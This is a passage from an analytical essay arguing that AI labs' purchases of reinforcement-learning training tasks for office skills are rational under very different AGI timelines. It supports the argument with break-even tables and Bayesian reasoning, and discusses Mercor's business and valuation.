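None of this requires AGI, and the same calculation shows how little the prospect of AGI changes the decision. Let h be the chance, each year, that models become able to learn the skill unaided, which would make the purchased training worthless. If profits arrive at the end of each year in which this has not yet happened, the expected number of years of profit is:

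$$Y = \frac{1-h}{h}$$

| Chance per year that the training becomes worthless | Expected years of profit | Customers needed at $600 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 630 |
| 20% | 4 | about 1,400 |
| 50% | 1 | about 5,700 |
| 80% | 0.25 | about 23,000 |

Even someone who thinks human-like learning has an 80 percent chance of arriving within a year should buy the spreadsheet tasks if 23,000 customers will pay for the result. Patel's dilemma therefore fails for widely used software, because a person can consistently expect AGI very soon and still pay for training now.

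The real sums could be worse because competitors can buy the same tasks. If every model is equally good at pivot tables, no company can charge $600 extra for that skill. Barber and Denain report that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. That would raise the total to $6.4 million to $7.4 million, and the number of customers needed in the first year to 10,700 to 12,300. Even then, a competitor could order similar tasks from someone else.

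A company may also have to repeat the training for each new model. If it does this in full every year, the computing alone costs $2.4 million a year, or the profit from 4,000 customers. Other costs come only once. Kourabi and Patel say that laboratories reuse their website copies for later models and feed records of earlier attempts back into training. But tasks become less useful for training as models improve. One person told Barber and Denain that a task might be worth dropping once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

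### Common skills and local skills

The insurer in the table has claims rules that are as particular to one company as the laboratory's slides, but training on those rules still pays because 10,000 people apply them every day. Whether training pays therefore depends more on how often a skill is used than on how many companies use it.

Patel's strongest examples are small tasks that change from day to day and so hardly repeat. At $3,400 per task, a skill worth $20,000 a year that lasts three years would justify paying for only 17 training tasks, which is probably too few to teach much by RL. For skills like these, an AI needs good notes, the ability to build itself a small tool, or the kind of on-the-job learning that Patel thinks is years away.

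Foody agrees that local skills are essential but draws a different conclusion. He writes that models lack two kinds of knowledge needed for professional work, and that agents fail without both: how to do a task and how a particular company does it. Mercor now offers to build tests from a customer's work and train a model to pass them. Foody says a company that starts from a capable open model, whose weights anyone can download, needs only "a fraction of the resources required at the frontier".

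He is selling the service, but cheaper training would change the result. If an agent could write tasks for $20 each and a small model could practice each one for $100, then 100 tasks would cost $12,000, and the biology laboratory would recover that in about seven months. Programming is closest to this point. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that searched 450,000 changes to public software projects and turned 21,336 of them into tasks with working tests. A biology laboratory has no such archive, and somebody there would still have to check which slides the model had read correctly.

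If prices do not fall that far, companies will train models thoroughly in widespread skills and the procedures of very large employers, and much less in everything else. AI will then be very good at the parts of a job that thousands of people share, but human colleagues will still have to supply the knowledge of how their particular office works. This limits how many whole jobs AI can take over.

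### Which beliefs make the spending rational

A company that buys reinforcement learning tasks for a common skill has to believe that the training will work and that enough customers will pay for the improvement before competitors or better models make it worthless. Someone can believe both whether they expect AGI in 2028, in 2060 or never. LeCun, for example, could consistently call the same purchase useless for reaching human-level intelligence but sensible for a software business.

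The spending is irrational for someone who thinks a human-like learner is only weeks away, because the tasks would not have time to earn back their cost. It is also hard to defend if a company cares only about AGI, already has plenty of money, and expects office tasks to teach the model nothing general. A company could make the opposite mistake with local skills by paying for thousands of laboratory-specific tasks in the belief that they would soon add up to a general office worker. That belief relies on a degree of transfer that nobody has demonstrated.

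Since people with such different expectations can all justify the purchase, it reveals little about what they expect. Patel thinks otherwise. He infers from the purchase of office skills that the laboratories expect models to go on generalizing poorly and learning badly on the job. Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how strong this evidence is:

$$\frac{P(\text{near} \mid \text{buys})}{P(\text{far} \mid \text{buys})} = \frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{far})} \times \frac{P(\text{buys} \mid \text{near})}{P(\text{buys} \mid \text{far})}$$

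A company might buy office tasks with a probability of 90 percent if it thinks AGI is near and 95 percent if it thinks AGI is far off. An observer who started at even odds and then saw the company buy the tasks should lower the probability that it thinks AGI is near from 50 percent to about 49 percent. The 90 and 95 are invented, but the break-even calculations suggest that the real probabilities are also close together. The purchases do show that the companies expect their next models to lack these skills without special training, but that belief only covers the coming year or so.

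A large company's purchases may also not reflect a single belief about AGI. At Google DeepMind, researchers on different teams drive the buying, according to Kourabi and Patel. In China, a purchasing manager told Z Finance that big technology companies had approved huge budgets for chips and data at the start of the year but could not get enough chips. With the data budget already approved, buying more data seemed unlikely to make the results worse.

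How a company gets its data is somewhat better evidence of its expectations about AGI than whether it buys any. OpenAI, for example, is building up its own staff to produce human data. This makes more sense if it expects to need such data for years, though it might recover the cost sooner by avoiding suppliers' profit margins.

Mercor's investors have taken a clearer position than its customers. In November 2026 they valued the company at $20 billion. That is about 20 times its annual gross profit, based on a gross margin of about 33 percent and Sacra's estimate of $3 billion in annualized revenue, so the investment makes sense only if demand lasts or grows a great deal. According to 周, Mercor has told potential investors that it expects nearly $69 billion of revenue in 2030, 57 percent of it from large companies outside the AI business. Much of that revenue would come from testing and training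 models on each customer's own way of working. A model that could learn this by itself would still need testing, but the customer would have much less reason to pay for training. Mercor's forecast is therefore hard to reconcile with AGI of Patel's kind arriving before 2030.

If an AI company stopped buying training tasks, that would be more informative than its purchases are. If it stopped ordering office tasks while customers were still paying for better office work, and its models kept improving at that work, the company would probably have found a way for them to learn without the tasks.
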